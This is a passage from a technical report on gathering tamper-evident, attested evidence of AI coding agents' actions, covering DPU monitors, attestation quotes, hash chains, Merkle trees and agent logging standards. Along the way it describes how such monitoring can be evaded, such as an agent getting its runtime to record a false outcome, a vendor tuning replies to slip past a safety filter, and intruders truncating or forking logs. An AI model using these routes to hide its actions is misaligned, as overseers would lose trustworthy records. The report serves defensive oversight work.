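Even if Argus read everything correctly, it would show only part of what an investigator needs. It might record that `python fix.py` opened a file of customer data and then connected to an outside address, but the agent's reasons are not in kernel memory. The user's request and the model's replies may be in the runtime's memory, but Argus does not collect them. An investigator would have to look for an explanation in the model traffic, and the model's stated reason might be wrong.

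### Checking file access with DOCA Vault

DOCA Vault, which checks file requests to networked storage, can apply different rules to different processes. For instance, an operator could let the coding agent's processes read the project's source code but not a folder of customer records. According to NVIDIA, Vault can also restrict which programs run and prevent unauthorised processes from creating files.

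Every request to that storage passes through the card, so Vault avoids the gaps between periodic scans. Even a program that runs for 5 milliseconds must send its request to the card and wait for the answer. But Vault also has to identify the process that made the request, and NVIDIA says it gets that context from Argus. If the process started after Argus's last scan, Vault might read the host's memory again, refuse the request or fall back on a general rule. NVIDIA does not explain in its account which of these happens.

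NVIDIA claims that Vault continues to enforce its policy even if the host's operating system is compromised. This is plausible for a rule that blocks all access to a folder, since the card can apply it without information from the host. The claim is less plausible for a rule about particular processes, because an attacker who controls the kernel could run code inside a permitted process. Vault would then receive a request from a permitted process for a permitted file.

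### Confidential virtual machines

Some customers don't want anyone else to read their workloads' memory, including the company that runs the server. Newer processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a workload and usually encrypts its memory so that the host's administrator cannot read or change it. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

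This protection conflicts with memory introspection. According to NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing on Hopper, an earlier generation of its GPUs, the processors in those systems do not allow outside entities to access the virtual machine's memory, and devices such as GPUs cannot read it directly. A DPU is also an outside device, so the same restriction should stop Argus from reading the process list inside the virtual machine. At most, Argus could read the areas that the virtual machine deliberately shares with devices, such as network packet buffers.

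That is an inference from a document about GPUs, because the Argus guide does not mention confidential virtual machines. The guide does say that, if the operator enables NVIDIA-DPU support, Argus supports Kata Containers, which run each group of containers in a small virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers also list Kata, running on AMD and Intel processors with memory protection. Neither description establishes that Argus can read a Kata machine whose memory is encrypted, though an operator who read both could reasonably expect the two products to work together.

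Newer hardware standards may offer a way around the restriction by letting a confidential virtual machine admit a device after verifying its identity and software. The customer would then have to trust the card with the memory that the encryption was meant to protect. NVIDIA's Argus guide does not describe such an arrangement.

Without one, Argus could still report on the host outside the virtual machine, where all the agent's activity would look like a single large process. Tower could still read the agent's network traffic if software inside the machine accepted Tower's certificate. To get records of individual processes, the operator would need a recorder inside the virtual machine, on the same operating system as the agent.

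## Proving which device and software produced a record

A DPU is a computer, and someone with administrator access to it could replace Tower with a version that writes false records. If an investigator queried the card to find out which software it runs, the modified version could return the same response as the original. Attestation instead gets this information from a part of the card that the replaceable software cannot alter.

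### Measured boot

Computers start in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads a boot loader, the boot loader loads the operating system, and the operating system starts other programs, such as a monitor. In a measured boot, the measurement that each stage takes of the next goes into a protected register. Many servers keep such registers in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the register. It can only hand the chip a measurement *m*, and the chip then computes

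*R*_new = SHA-256(*R*_old ‖ *m*),

where ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on.

SHA-256 values are too long to follow by eye, so the table below replaces the hash with a toy formula that multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The invented measurements are 412 for the boot loader, 236 for the monitor, and 877 for the operating system, or 878 after someone has modified the operating system.

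| Register after measuring | Original software | Modified operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| Boot loader | 412 | 412 |
| Operating system | 688 | 689 |
| Monitor | 627 | 658 |

The final values differ even though the boot loader and the monitor are the same in both columns. The order of measurement also affects the final value. If the machine had measured the original operating system before the boot loader, the register would have ended at 379.

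An attacker who modified the operating system could defeat the toy formula just by using a monitor with a measurement of 205, which would bring the register back to 627. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that restores the expected final value.

The modified operating system could still give the chip a false measurement of the monitor. But the boot loader measured the operating system before running it, and no later update can remove that measurement from the register. The same reasoning applies to every stage except the root of trust, because nothing measures it.

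### Quotes and reference values

The register is useful to someone elsewhere only if the device can prove what it contains. The chip therefore signs the register's value *R* together with a random number *n*:

*q* = Sign(*sk*, H(*R* ‖ *n*)).

This signed statement is called a quote, and *n* is called a nonce. The party that checks the evidence, the verifier, proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier picks a new nonce and sends it to the device.
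2. The device returns the quote, the register's value and the certificates for its key.
3. The verifier follows the certificates to a manufacturer it trusts, then checks the signature.
4. It checks that the quote contains the nonce it has just sent.
5. It compares *R* with a reference value, which is the value that approved software should produce.

Without the nonce, a compromised device could save a quote made while its software was intact and resend it whenever someone asked for one.

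A mismatch in the last step shows that something changed but not what, so devices often also send a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the register calculation using the log. If the result equals the signed value, the verifier can trust the log and look for the entry that differs.

The usual vocabulary for attestation comes from RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published in January 2023. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) summarises its main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. For the record of the upload, the DPU is the attester, a checking service is the verifier, and the investigator is the relying party. RFC 9334 also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, or a marker that changes at intervals,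 where a nonce for each check would be impractical.

Sokolov sees the scheme's main value in its separation of roles, which a self-report lacks. The separation is weaker when one organisation owns the DPU, runs the verifier and chooses the reference values, and cryptography does not solve this problem of control.

### What BlueField-3 proves about itself

NVIDIA has documented attestation in detail for BlueField-3, the generation before the card that Sentry uses. The card sends a signed list of separate measurements instead of one accumulated register, but the verifier's work is much the same. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* has eleven entries, grouped here by subject:

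| What the card reports | Entries | Does NVIDIA supply a reference value? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version | 1 | Yes |
| Hashes of the firmware for the security controller, the network hardware and the Arm cores | 3 | Yes |
| Hashes of the counters that stop a return to older firmware | 2 | No |
| Hashes of security settings | 4 | No |
| Device identifier | 1 | Yes |

The entries without reference values are "instance-based", so they probably differ from card to card. To check them, an operator would have to record each card's values while the card was in a known good state. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* describes the published reference values as covering the measurements that affect the device's security, but security settings and rollback counters surely affect it too. A verifier that relied only on the published values could accept a card with genuine firmware but weakened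 settings.

The more important gap for attested telemetry is that no entry covers the DPU's operating system, Argus or Tower. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the card and runs its hardware. It loads an operating system, and the monitoring services run on top of that. If an intruder with administrator access to the DPU replaced Argus with a version that skipped every process named `python`, all eleven measurements could stay the same. The firmware may check the operating system's signature before starting it, and an operator could use other tools to measure the services, but the eleven entries would still not be evidence about Argus.

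It's unclear how much of this applies to BlueField-4. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's device attestation guide includes BlueField-3 and several newer network cards and switches, but not BlueField-4. The omission is weak evidence that BlueField-4 lacks the feature, because documentation and support can arrive at different times. For example, an earlier edition of the BlueField-3 list included the same measurements with a note that support would follow in a later release.

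### Who signs, and how often anyone checks

A quote from BlueField-3 is convincing only if the signing key belongs to a real card. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered L1 to L6, in which each authenticates the next. L1 to L3 come with the card's software image. NVIDIA adds L4 during production and stores it in write-protected memory. The root of trust and other privileged code on the card create L5 and L6 each time the card starts and keep them in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The private key for L6 is used to sign the measurements.

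L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of replaceable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. BlueField-3 follows an approach called DICE, in which a device normally derives its keys from a built-in secret and the hash of its firmware, so changing the firmware changes the keys. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware specifications, says that the old certificate no longer applies once the key pair changes.

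NVIDIA is at the top of the chain. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers a related product, explains that the company anchors the certificates for each device's key in its own certificate authority. BlueField-3 also has room for customers' certificate chains, but the management interface described in NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* supports only the slot with NVIDIA's chain. An operator who uses that interface therefore relies on NVIDIA having issued certificates only to genuine cards, and on nobody having extracted a card's key.

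To check a card through the same interface, the verifier sends a request with a 32-byte nonce to the card's management controller, a small separate computer. The controller returns a task number, and the verifier polls that task until the signed measurements are ready. Each request also adds an entry to the controller's event log. NVIDIA requires a new nonce for every request, although one of its two sample commands omits the nonce.

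NVIDIA does not specify how often to run these checks. The card responds on request, so the operator decides how often to check it. Suppose the operator checks a card at 14:00 and at 15:00, and both checks succeed. An intruder could still have restarted the card with modified firmware at 14:01, used it to write a false record at 14:02, and restarted it with the approved firmware by 14:30, because each check describes the card only at the moment it runs. To trust a record written between checks, an investigator would need evidence that the card had not restarted in that time, or something in the record that only the approved software could have put there.

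### What NVIDIA means by "attested telemetry"

A signature from an attested key on every record would provide evidence of which device and software produced it. NVIDIA's published record format for Argus has no field for a signature, a quote or a nonce. Each record includes a message number, a time, the version of Argus, and the DPU's network names and addresses, followed by details of the host and the event. A program designed to follow the format could write a record with the same fields, including the line that names NVIDIA as the vendor.

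One field, `process_attestation_details`, does have "attestation" in its name. It accompanies alerts about unfamiliar programs and contains the name, folder, size and hashes of a file on the host. These details describe the software that Argus was watching and are not evidence about Argus itself.

NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* uses "attestation" in a similar way. In its sample application, the DPU hashes the memory pages that should never change in one host process and compares them with hashes from a safe starting point. It repeats this check at a set interval, such as every three seconds, reports a pass or a fail each time, and stops at the first failure. This is a useful test of a host program, but the DPU is acting as what RFC 9334 calls the verifier, and it produces no signed evidence for anyone else. The "attested insights" that NVIDIA promises from Argus may well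 be attested in this sense.

How records leave the card matters more when they are unsigned. NVIDIA's sample settings for Fluent Bit, a program that collects and forwards log entries, accept unencrypted connections from any network address. Unless a firewall blocked the port, another machine could submit invented records. The sample for a different collector, Vector, accepts connections only from programs running alongside it. An operator can also encrypt the connection and require a certificate from the sender, which would block senders without a valid one. But the stored record would still contain nothing an investigator could later use to check its origin.

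NVIDIA's documentation therefore supports "attested telemetry" only in a fairly limited sense. A BlueField card can prove on request which firmware it runs, and software on that card produces records, but the documentation does not show that an attested key signs each record. Sentry could add signatures after Argus writes its entries, and NVIDIA's October post promises "tamper-evident traceability of agent activity". Until NVIDIA publishes the record format, a buyer should ask which key signs a record and which measurements a verifier would see in that key's certificate.

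### Binding one record to a quote

Sokolov has tested a stricter arrangement on a small scale. He started with an "action evidence package", a signed record in which an agent's runtime logs what the agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. He wanted to tie the outcome to proof of the machine's state, so that nobody could later attach the proof to a different outcome.

A quote has a field for data chosen by the requester, which normally holds the nonce. Sokolov filled it with a value *d* made from the nonce and the SHA-256 hash of the outcome, so the chip computed Sign(*sk*, H(*R* ‖ *d*)). A verifier that knows the nonce and has the record can recompute *d* and check whether it matches the one in the quote.

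The experiment ran on one workstation. A program called swtpm imitated a TPM, and a simulated boot filled four of its registers, the last with a stand-in for the agent's model. Sokolov then ran four cases through a simple verifier he had written for the experiment.

| Case | What the verifier received | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | A quote with the expected registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
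| Changed model measurement | A valid signature, but a different value in the model's register | Contested |
| Replayed quote | The quote from the good state, in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A false outcome, presented with the quote from the good state | Rejected before any verdict |

The verdicts are meant for reviewers who don't read register values. Sokolov pairs each verdict with a judgment about permission, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. He is most interested in the pairing of "authorised" with "contested", where the runtime's log shows nothing unauthorised but the machine was not in the state the operator claimed. In his experiment the record was always authorised, so it covered three of the nine possible pairs.

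All four cases produced the intended results, but Sokolov cautions that this proves little. His main caveat is that he used an emulated TPM instead of a real security chip. An emulated TPM is an ordinary program, and whoever controls the workstation can read its keys, so the test demonstrates the protocol but provides no hardware guarantee. The verifier checked signatures, nonces and registers but not the manufacturer's certificates. The agent's record was synthetic, and the "model" was a made-up hash, so changing it did not involve measuring a different model file. He tested only one way for evidence to expire, and the match between his verdicts and the draft standards for reporting such results is provisional. He is also keeping the scripts and logs private, available on request, until a later study with real hardware.

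These results are largely expected, since any working signature check detects a changed hash. The experiment is still useful as a working example of the steps, but it leaves out what may be an agent's most likely attack, falsifying the outcome before the quote exists. If the coding agent tricked an unmodified runtime into recording "upload failed" when the upload had succeeded, the runtime would hash the false outcome, the chip would sign it, and the verdict would be "attested".

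Sokolov addresses a different limit. Most language model systems pick each word partly at random, so a third party who reran the same model on the same input could get another answer. The attestation quote shows that someone bound this outcome to this machine state, but not that the model had to produce that outcome. To make the run repeatable, the operator would have to record the random number generator's state and keep the numerical software fixed, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

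### Signing thousands of records

Producing a quote for every record would probably be too slow for a busy DPU. If a security chip took 0.2 seconds per quote (an illustrative figure), it would need 1.6 seconds to sign the eight records that Argus wrote about `sleep 100`. A rack with thousands of agents would produce records far faster than the chip could sign them.

Systems can avoid the problem with a second key. When the monitor starts, it creates its own key pair, and the device puts a hash of the public key into a quote, where Sokolov put the outcome. The verifier checks this quote once. From then on, the monitor signs each record with the private key, and anyone can trace the signature back to the quote. Each signature takes a small fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

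This would also expose the restart at 14:01, if the monitor's key is kept only in memory and lost when the card restarts. The modified software would have to create a new key, and the quote for that key would contain the wrong measurements. The investigator would see that the 14:02 record had no signature from an approved key, even though the hourly checks had all passed.

The scheme works only if the quote covers the monitor and a rule stops other software from obtaining a quote for its own key. BlueField-3's eleven measurements would not be enough, because they cover nothing above the firmware. The signatures also would not reveal missing records.

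### What a valid attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it works correctly. If an approved version of Argus misread the process list of one Linux release, every card with that version would have the right hash and make the same mistake. Once someone has found the error, the operator can withdraw the reference value and use attestation to see which cards still run the faulty version.

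A boot measurement can also be out of date even when its signature is new. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running monitor to change its instructions in memory, the register still contains the hash of the program as it was before it started. When the verifier sends a fresh nonce an hour later, the device returns a newly signed quote with the old measurement. The verifier can use the nonce to rule out an old signature, but not to tell when the device last measured the software.

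Some systems keep measuring software after the machine boots. Sokolov mentions Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as the system uses them, and Keylime, which repeatedly checks a machine's quotes against reference values. Together they could reveal a replaced program file while the machine is running, but not an attack that changes only the program's memory. The App Shield sample repeatedly hashes memory pages to detect such attacks, but it protects a process on the host, and a DPU would need another device to do the same for it.

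Changing a program's settings can also weaken it without changing its hash. Argus reads its scan delay from a configuration file, so raising the delay from one second to ten minutes would leave the program's hash the same but cut the chance of catching a 200-millisecond process from one in five to one in 3,000. Similarly, an unchanged Tower gateway will forward everything if it has a rule that allows everything. An operator could have the card measure these files too, but every legitimate rule change would then need a new reference value, and agents' rules may change daily.

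Approved software may be unsafe even if the measurements cover all the code and settings. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this point about credentials that a system issues to a program after checking its properties. Such a credential "authenticates the container and not the content". It shows that a trusted process is on the other end of the connection, but not what that process will do next. A language model's behavior is especially hard to infer from such a credential, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.

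For example, a company that sells access to an agent might promise that a safety filter examines every reply. The company could run the filter in a TEE, publish its code and give customers a quote for each reply. Customers could then verify that this filter had run on the reply instead of relying on the company's word, but they could not verify that the filter catches harmful replies. A dishonest company could even search for wordings that the filter lets through and build its agent to use them, and every quote would still be valid. To find out whether the filter works, someone would have to test it against the agent.

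### Attesting the agent's environment or a separate observer

The filter in that example runs next to the agent, while Sentry runs on another processor. A verifier can receive a valid quote in both designs, but the quotes describe different things.

With a TEE, the processor measures the contents of a protected virtual machine as it starts and signs the result. Before sending any data, a customer can then check that the operator started the agreed runtime with logging switched on. A recorder inside the virtual machine can log each command and file change as it happens, including activity that Argus probably could not see because the memory is encrypted. A TEE is also designed to guard against the people who run the server, whereas a DPU does little to restrain them if they control it.

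A TEE is less helpful against the agent because it isolates the virtual machine as a whole, and the agent's commands run inside it. The launch measurement covers the runtime but not scripts the model writes later. If such a script gains administrator rights in the virtual machine, it can edit the log, and the encryption will hide the edits from everyone outside. The operator could reduce this risk by putting the recorder in one protected virtual machine and running the agent's commands in another. The recorder would then capture only what passes between the two, much like a DPU.

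With an attested observer, by contrast, the DPU's quote supports only the claim that known software on a known card recorded the traffic and memory that reached it. The quote proves nothing about the agent, and it will look the same if the host runs an unapproved model or a modified runtime. The claim about the recording still holds if the agent takes over the host, but the agent can then falsify some of what the card reads there.

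The choice depends on the question. Sokolov asks whether the model version that an operator claims to have deployed produced a given output. A DPU can't be used to establish this, because it only has access to an address and a reply, and a different model could be running at the same address. The evidence has to come from the machine that runs the model, so when an outside company supplies the model, that company has to provide the evidence. Sokolov also mentions a purely mathematical method, in which the supplier proves that it carried out the model's calculations correctly.

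The observer provides better evidence of whether the coding agent uploaded 40 megabytes, because it is located where the data left the server. Sokolov compares a runtime's record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves, and hardware attestation to a sealed flight recorder. The flight recorder comparison fits a DPU better than the chip in his experiment, a TPM. A flight recorder records events throughout the flight, whereas a TPM's quote describes the state of the machine and contains no events.

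An operator can use both kinds of evidence by keeping the runtime's log in a TEE and Tower's record on the DPU, and obtaining an attestation quote from each. If the two records disagreed about the upload, the investigator would at least know which software had written each one.

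## Making edits and deletions of the log detectable

A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect whether records were later edited or deleted, though it does not necessarily prevent either. It needs several mechanisms, because one that exposes an edit may not expose a deletion. For example, signing each record would not reveal that a storage administrator had deleted the 14:02 record of the upload.

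### Chaining the records

In a hash chain, each record has a hash that also covers the previous hash:

*h*_i = H(*h*_(i−1) ‖ record_i).

A security chip does the same calculation on its register during a measured boot, but a log keeps every intermediate value. The toy formula from the measured boot example (multiply the old value by 31, add the new number, keep the remainder after dividing by 997) can stand in for SHA-256 again. Suppose four records correspond to the numbers 105, 340, 271 and 460. Someone then edits the second record to make it look as if the upload went to the approved package server, which changes the record's number to 341.

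| Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent downloads a package | 105 | 105 |
| 2. Agent uploads 40 megabytes | 604 | 605 |
| 3. Agent runs the build | 52 | 83 |
| 4. Agent calls the model | 78 | 42 |

If the editor changes only the record, a reader who repeats the calculation gets 605 where the log has 604. Deleting the record also breaks the chain, because the hash for the build would be 535 instead of 52.

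A more careful editor would also replace the later hashes, leaving 105, 605, 83 and 42, so that every link would be correct. A reader could detect this only by knowing that the last hash used to be 78. Someone must have stored that value where the editor couldn't change it, or the monitor must have signed it with a key the editor lacks. The chain is still useful because the operator has to protect only one 32-byte hash instead of the whole log.

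A chain protects only the fields that go into the hash. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft format for recording what agents do, hashes nine fields of each entry. Microsoft warns that version 1.0 leaves five optional fields out of the hash, including the identity of whoever approved the action, and plans to add them in version 1.1. The hash also omits the field for the policy's decision. Unless the program also copies the decision into a hashed field, someone could change it from "deny" to "allow" without breaking the chain.

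### Protecting old records after a break-in

An intruder who breaks into the DPU at 15:00 and copies the monitor's signing key could rewrite the 14:02 record, recompute the chain and sign the result. A log with forward integrity prevents this, because a break-in does not let the intruder forge earlier records. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined this property in 1997.

One way to achieve this is to change the key regularly. The monitor and the verifier start with the same secret key, *k*_1, and the monitor repeats three steps:

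1. It computes a tag for each record, a short code that depends on both the record and the current key.
2. At the end of the period, it derives the next key, *k*_(i+1) = H(*k*_i).
3. It erases the old key.

Nobody knows a practical way to run the hash backwards, so an intruder who obtains the current key can compute later keys but not earlier ones. If the monitor starts at 14:00 and changes keys every minute, an intruder who breaks in at 15:00 finds *k*_61. Forging the 14:02 record would require *k*_3, which the monitor erased almost an hour earlier.

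The monitor has to erase every copy of *k*_3, including any in backups of its memory. The verifier's copy of *k*_1 also needs protection, because anyone who has it can compute all the later keys. With signatures, the verifier doesn't need to hold a secret. The monitor can create a new key pair for each period, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key.

Forward integrity does not protect records written after the break-in, when the intruder has the current key. It also does not stop the intruder from deleting old records. But if the monitor changes its key after every record, the intruder cannot forge replacements for them. Suppose the log has 500 records and the intruder deletes the last 300. The intruder can leave the log ending at record 200, but cannot add a convincing record 201, because that would need *k*_201, which no longer exists.

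### Proving that one record is in the log

A hash chain is inconvenient when an outside investigator needs to see only one record. To connect that record to the latest hash, the operator has to hand over every record after it, because each one goes into the next hash. On a shared server, those records may include other customers' prompts.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the log computes H(*a* ‖ *b*) and H(*c* ‖ *d*), then hashes those two values together to get a hash called the root. To prove that the second record is in the log without revealing the other three, the operator supplies the record, *a* and H(*c* ‖ *d*). The investigator hashes the record to get *b*, uses the two supplied hashes to recompute the root, and compares the result with a root from a trusted source.

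Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. In a tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion records, it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A hash can still reveal a record's contents if there are only a few possibilities. If the only unknown in a neighbouring record is whether the decision was "allow" or "deny", the investigator can hash both versions and see which one matches. The monitor can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it.

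Merkle trees also allow a second kind of proof, that an older tree forms the beginning of a newer one. A reader who kept yesterday's root can therefore check that records have only been added since. Transparency logs, append-only logs open to outside checking, offer both kinds of proof. The best known is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use for TLS. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft proposal, would list agents' identities in such a log, using a hash of the signed document that first established each agent. Such a log could help an investigator establish that an identity existed, but it would not record what the agent did.

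### Cutting off the end, and other falsifications

Someone can falsify a log in at least four ways, and no single mechanism covers them all.

| Falsification | What exposes it | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | Hash chain or Merkle tree | A later hash or root that the editor could not change |
| Removing records from the middle | Hash chain, or a gap in the sequence numbers | Signatures or tags, so that nobody can renumber the rest |
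| Cutting off the end | Regular heartbeats | A copy of the heartbeats outside the intruder's reach |
| Showing different logs to different readers | Publication of the root | A place where all readers see the same root |

Sequence numbers show how many records are missing, which a hash chain alone does not. They also help when records arrive separately or out of order. Argus numbers its messages, but its published format has no signatures, so someone who deleted a stored record could renumber the ones that followed.

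Gaps also have innocent causes, such as a network fault. A monitor that drops events before numbering them is more troublesome because it leaves no gap. Microsoft's draft requires one component to discard the oldest event when a queue is full, and the queue holds 1,024 events by default. After five failed exports in a row, the component pauses exports for 60 seconds. If new events wait in the queue during that pause, about 17 events a second would fill it. The component must count the events it drops, but Microsoft only recommends reporting that count.

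A log that ends early has no gaps between its records, and its hash chain is correct up to the last remaining record, so it may look the same as the log of an agent that had nothing more to do. Readers can tell the two apart using heartbeats, which are signed messages that the monitor sends at a fixed interval even when nothing has happened. Each heartbeat contains the number and hash of the latest record. If a heartbeat gives the latest record as number 350 but the stored log ends at 200, then 150 records are missing.

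The interval limits how long a cut can go unnoticed. Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds and the reader allows 5 seconds for network delays. An intruder who stops the log just after the 14:02:00 heartbeat gets the most time, because the next is due at 14:03:00 and the reader raises the alarm at 14:03:05. For an interval *T* and an allowance *d*, the limit is

*T* + *d*.

This assumes that the intruder cannot produce valid heartbeats. It also limits the delay before the alarm but not the damage done in the meantime, since the 40-megabyte upload takes about a third of a second over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. An intruder who cut the log at 14:02:50 could also remove every record since the last heartbeat, and the alarm would show that the log had stopped but not what had happened.

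Even heartbeats sent every second would take up only about 44 megabytes a day at 512 bytes each. False alarms are probably a bigger problem than storage, since a restarted card or an overloaded network can delay a heartbeat too. The operator also has to decide how to respond to a missed heartbeat. Cutting off the agent at once is safer, but a brief network fault could then stop work across a whole rack.

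Someone also has to watch for the heartbeats. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) spreads that job across a company's network by having machines audit one another's logs. A TEE on each machine protects the key that signs its log.

The last row of the table concerns the operator as well as intruders. Whoever controls the signing key can produce two complete logs, one with the upload and one without, both with correct chains and valid signatures. A customer and a regulator who each received a different version would see nothing wrong until they compared roots. Publishing the root makes that comparison possible but does not ensure that anyone does it.

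### HardLog and the delay before protection

A hash chain cannot protect a log entry until the entry reaches the protecting device. An ordinary server first collects entries in memory, because sending each one to safe storage immediately would slow the server too much. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) note in *HARDLOG* that existing systems may take tens of seconds to protect a batch. An intruder who gains control of the server in that time can alter the entries that reveal the break-in.

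HardLog shortens the delay with a dedicated audit device that accepts new entries but does not let the host change old ones. Before a rare, security-critical event, the host waits until the log so far has reached the device. During frequent, less critical events, the host keeps working and sends the entries within a fixed time, which was at most 15 milliseconds in the Linux prototype. Ahmad and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 6.3% when they ran a range of programs with the prototype.

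Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long, because a simple attack altered log entries in about 5 milliseconds in later tests by other researchers. An operator would therefore need to classify as critical any event that could give an intruder control of the host, but an attack through an unknown flaw may not involve any of these events. HardLog also seems to have remained a research project, since the owner archived Ahmad and colleagues' code repository in August 2025.

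HardLog stores what the host's kernel sends it, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can add false entries, but the device still protects the old ones. Tower writes its records of network traffic on the DPU, so none of them wait in the host's memory. The runtime's log has no such protection, and it may contain command output that never crosses the network. An operator could get some of HardLog's benefit by sending each entry of that log to the DPU before the runtime carries out the next command.

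### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these mechanisms in a logging system for agents and tests what each one contributes. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, intercepts each of the agent's tool calls and records the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent had consulted, hashes of the software, and any other agent that had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

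The recorder chains these events and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them. It then links each tree's root, *M*_t, to the previous batch:

*R*_t = H(*M*_t ‖ *R*_(t−1)).

Finally, it publishes *R*_t on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily rewrite it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows the number of positions at which the verifier detected the tampering. It detected none when the log had no chain.

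| Falsification | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Change the order | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Present a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later event contained its hash. Merkle trees seem to solve this partly because the log's 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was in a finished batch that already had a root. A log in use would usually end partway through a batch, with up to 99 events that no root covers yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, after a break-in, detecting deletions from the end of the log requires a copy outside the host.

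The simulated editor apparently also left the later hashes unchanged. A more careful editor would recompute them to produce a second valid version of the log, which only the published roots exposed. The last row of the table is therefore the most relevant to detecting a capable attacker.

The recorder adds little overhead, typically about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event on top of the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging took. The paper's summary describes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as the added overhead, but its detailed results show that these are totals. Finishing a batch took longer, around 30 milliseconds, which most tool calls could absorb.

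Publishing more often leaves less recent history for an intruder to rewrite, but costs more. At one event per second, publishing in batches of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events unpublished. For batches of that size, Bindschaedler and colleagues project a cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Batches of ten shorten the gap to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95. These projections combine measurements from a test network with assumed prices, and real prices fluctuate.

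Batches of a fixed size would be a poor choice for a busy DPU. If 11,000 agents in a rack each produced one event a second, publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about $22,000 a day even at the lower price. If the DPU instead put all the rack's events into one tree and published its root every 100 seconds, it would publish 864 roots a day, for about $2.

Many operators would not need a blockchain. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two organisations can agree on a transparency log or a timestamping service, either may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral third party. The blockchain holds only the roots, so the operator still has to keep the events and produce them when asked.

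The prototype also relies on self-reporting, because it runs as part of the agent's own software. It cannot record actions that bypass it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest moving the program that handles tool calls into an attested TEE, but leave that to future work.

### TRACE and the IETF draft

An outside investigator also needs to know how to read a record. Two specifications from 2026 propose common formats for agent records, but the formats cover quite different information.

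*TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) comes from OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the specification, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers. The announcement cited nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks as a sign of interest, though automated systems can account for many such downloads. It also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) later noted that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed the coalition from their statements.

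*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes the other format in a draft submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, and this one is not yet a standard. The current version, dated 31 August, replaces one from February.

| | TRACE v0.1 | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Format profile, agent's identity, public key | Format version, record and session identifiers |
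| Model | Supplier, name, version, hash of the weights | Supplier and name |
| Environment | Processor type, measurement, link to reference values | Optional: working folder, sandboxes, state of the code repository |
| Rules | Hash, version and enforcement mode of the policy; classification of the data | No dedicated field |
| Actions | Hash of the tool-call transcript and the number of calls | Messages, tool calls, results, reasoning, system events |
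| Origin of software or files | Who built the software, with its hash | Optional: recording tool, and who wrote which lines |
| Attestation result | Verifier's verdict, name and policy | No dedicated field |
| Time | Time of issue | Optional: start, end and time of each entry |
| Who signs | Apparently the attested runtime | Whoever produces the record |
| Where the log's root is public | The project's public Merkle registry | Optional: a transparency service, which returns a receipt |

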